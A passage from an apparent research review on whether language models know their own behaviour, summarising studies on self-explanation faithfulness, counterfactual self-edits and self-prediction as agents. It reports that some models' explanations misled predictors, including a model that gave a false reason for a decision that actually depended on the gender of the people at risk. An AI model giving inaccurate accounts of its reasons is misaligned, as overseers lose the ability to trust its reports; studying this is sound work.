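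Models' explanations of their answers also reflect some self-knowledge. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models explained decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 said it let a car drive into four men because it preferred not to intervene, but it did intervene when the four people in the car's path were women.

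Language models find precise questions about their own decisions harder to answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven models guessed from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, then tried to change these details so that their guess would flip. The changes worked 97% of the time when any change would do, but only 36% of the time when the models had to find the smallest one. They usually changed too little. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models are better at flipping their own answers, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, but the study did not check whether a smaller change would have been enough.

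### What the world would do in reply

Nearly all of these tests concern the self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, the probability of an action after a history. When a model answers a single question, the world doesn't respond in a way the model could have predicted wrongly. The tests therefore provide little evidence about $\rho(e \mid h, a)$, the model's belief about how the world would respond to an action. This was the belief that was false in the case of the boxes.

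Some of Blandfort and Pawar's tests involve agents that use tools or deal with simulated customers over many steps. The models saw only the opening situation when making their predictions, but their later behaviour depended on how the tools and customers responded. A bad prediction could therefore come from a wrong belief about either the model or its surroundings. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is much harder for a model to predict its behaviour as such an agent than to predict a single answer, because it would have to simulate itself in a representative sample of situations.

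A copy can't fill this gap. It can show a model what it would say, but two copies that learned from the expert will both expect a prize in whichever box they open. The padlock experiment measured a belief about how the world would respond, since it compared how confidently the model expected the lock to open with how often it did. A researcher could test a language model in the same way by asking it what the computer will return for commands an expert chose and for commands the model guessed. If the model is equally confident about both but predicts the results of its own guesses less accurately, it is treating those guesses as an expert's knowledge.
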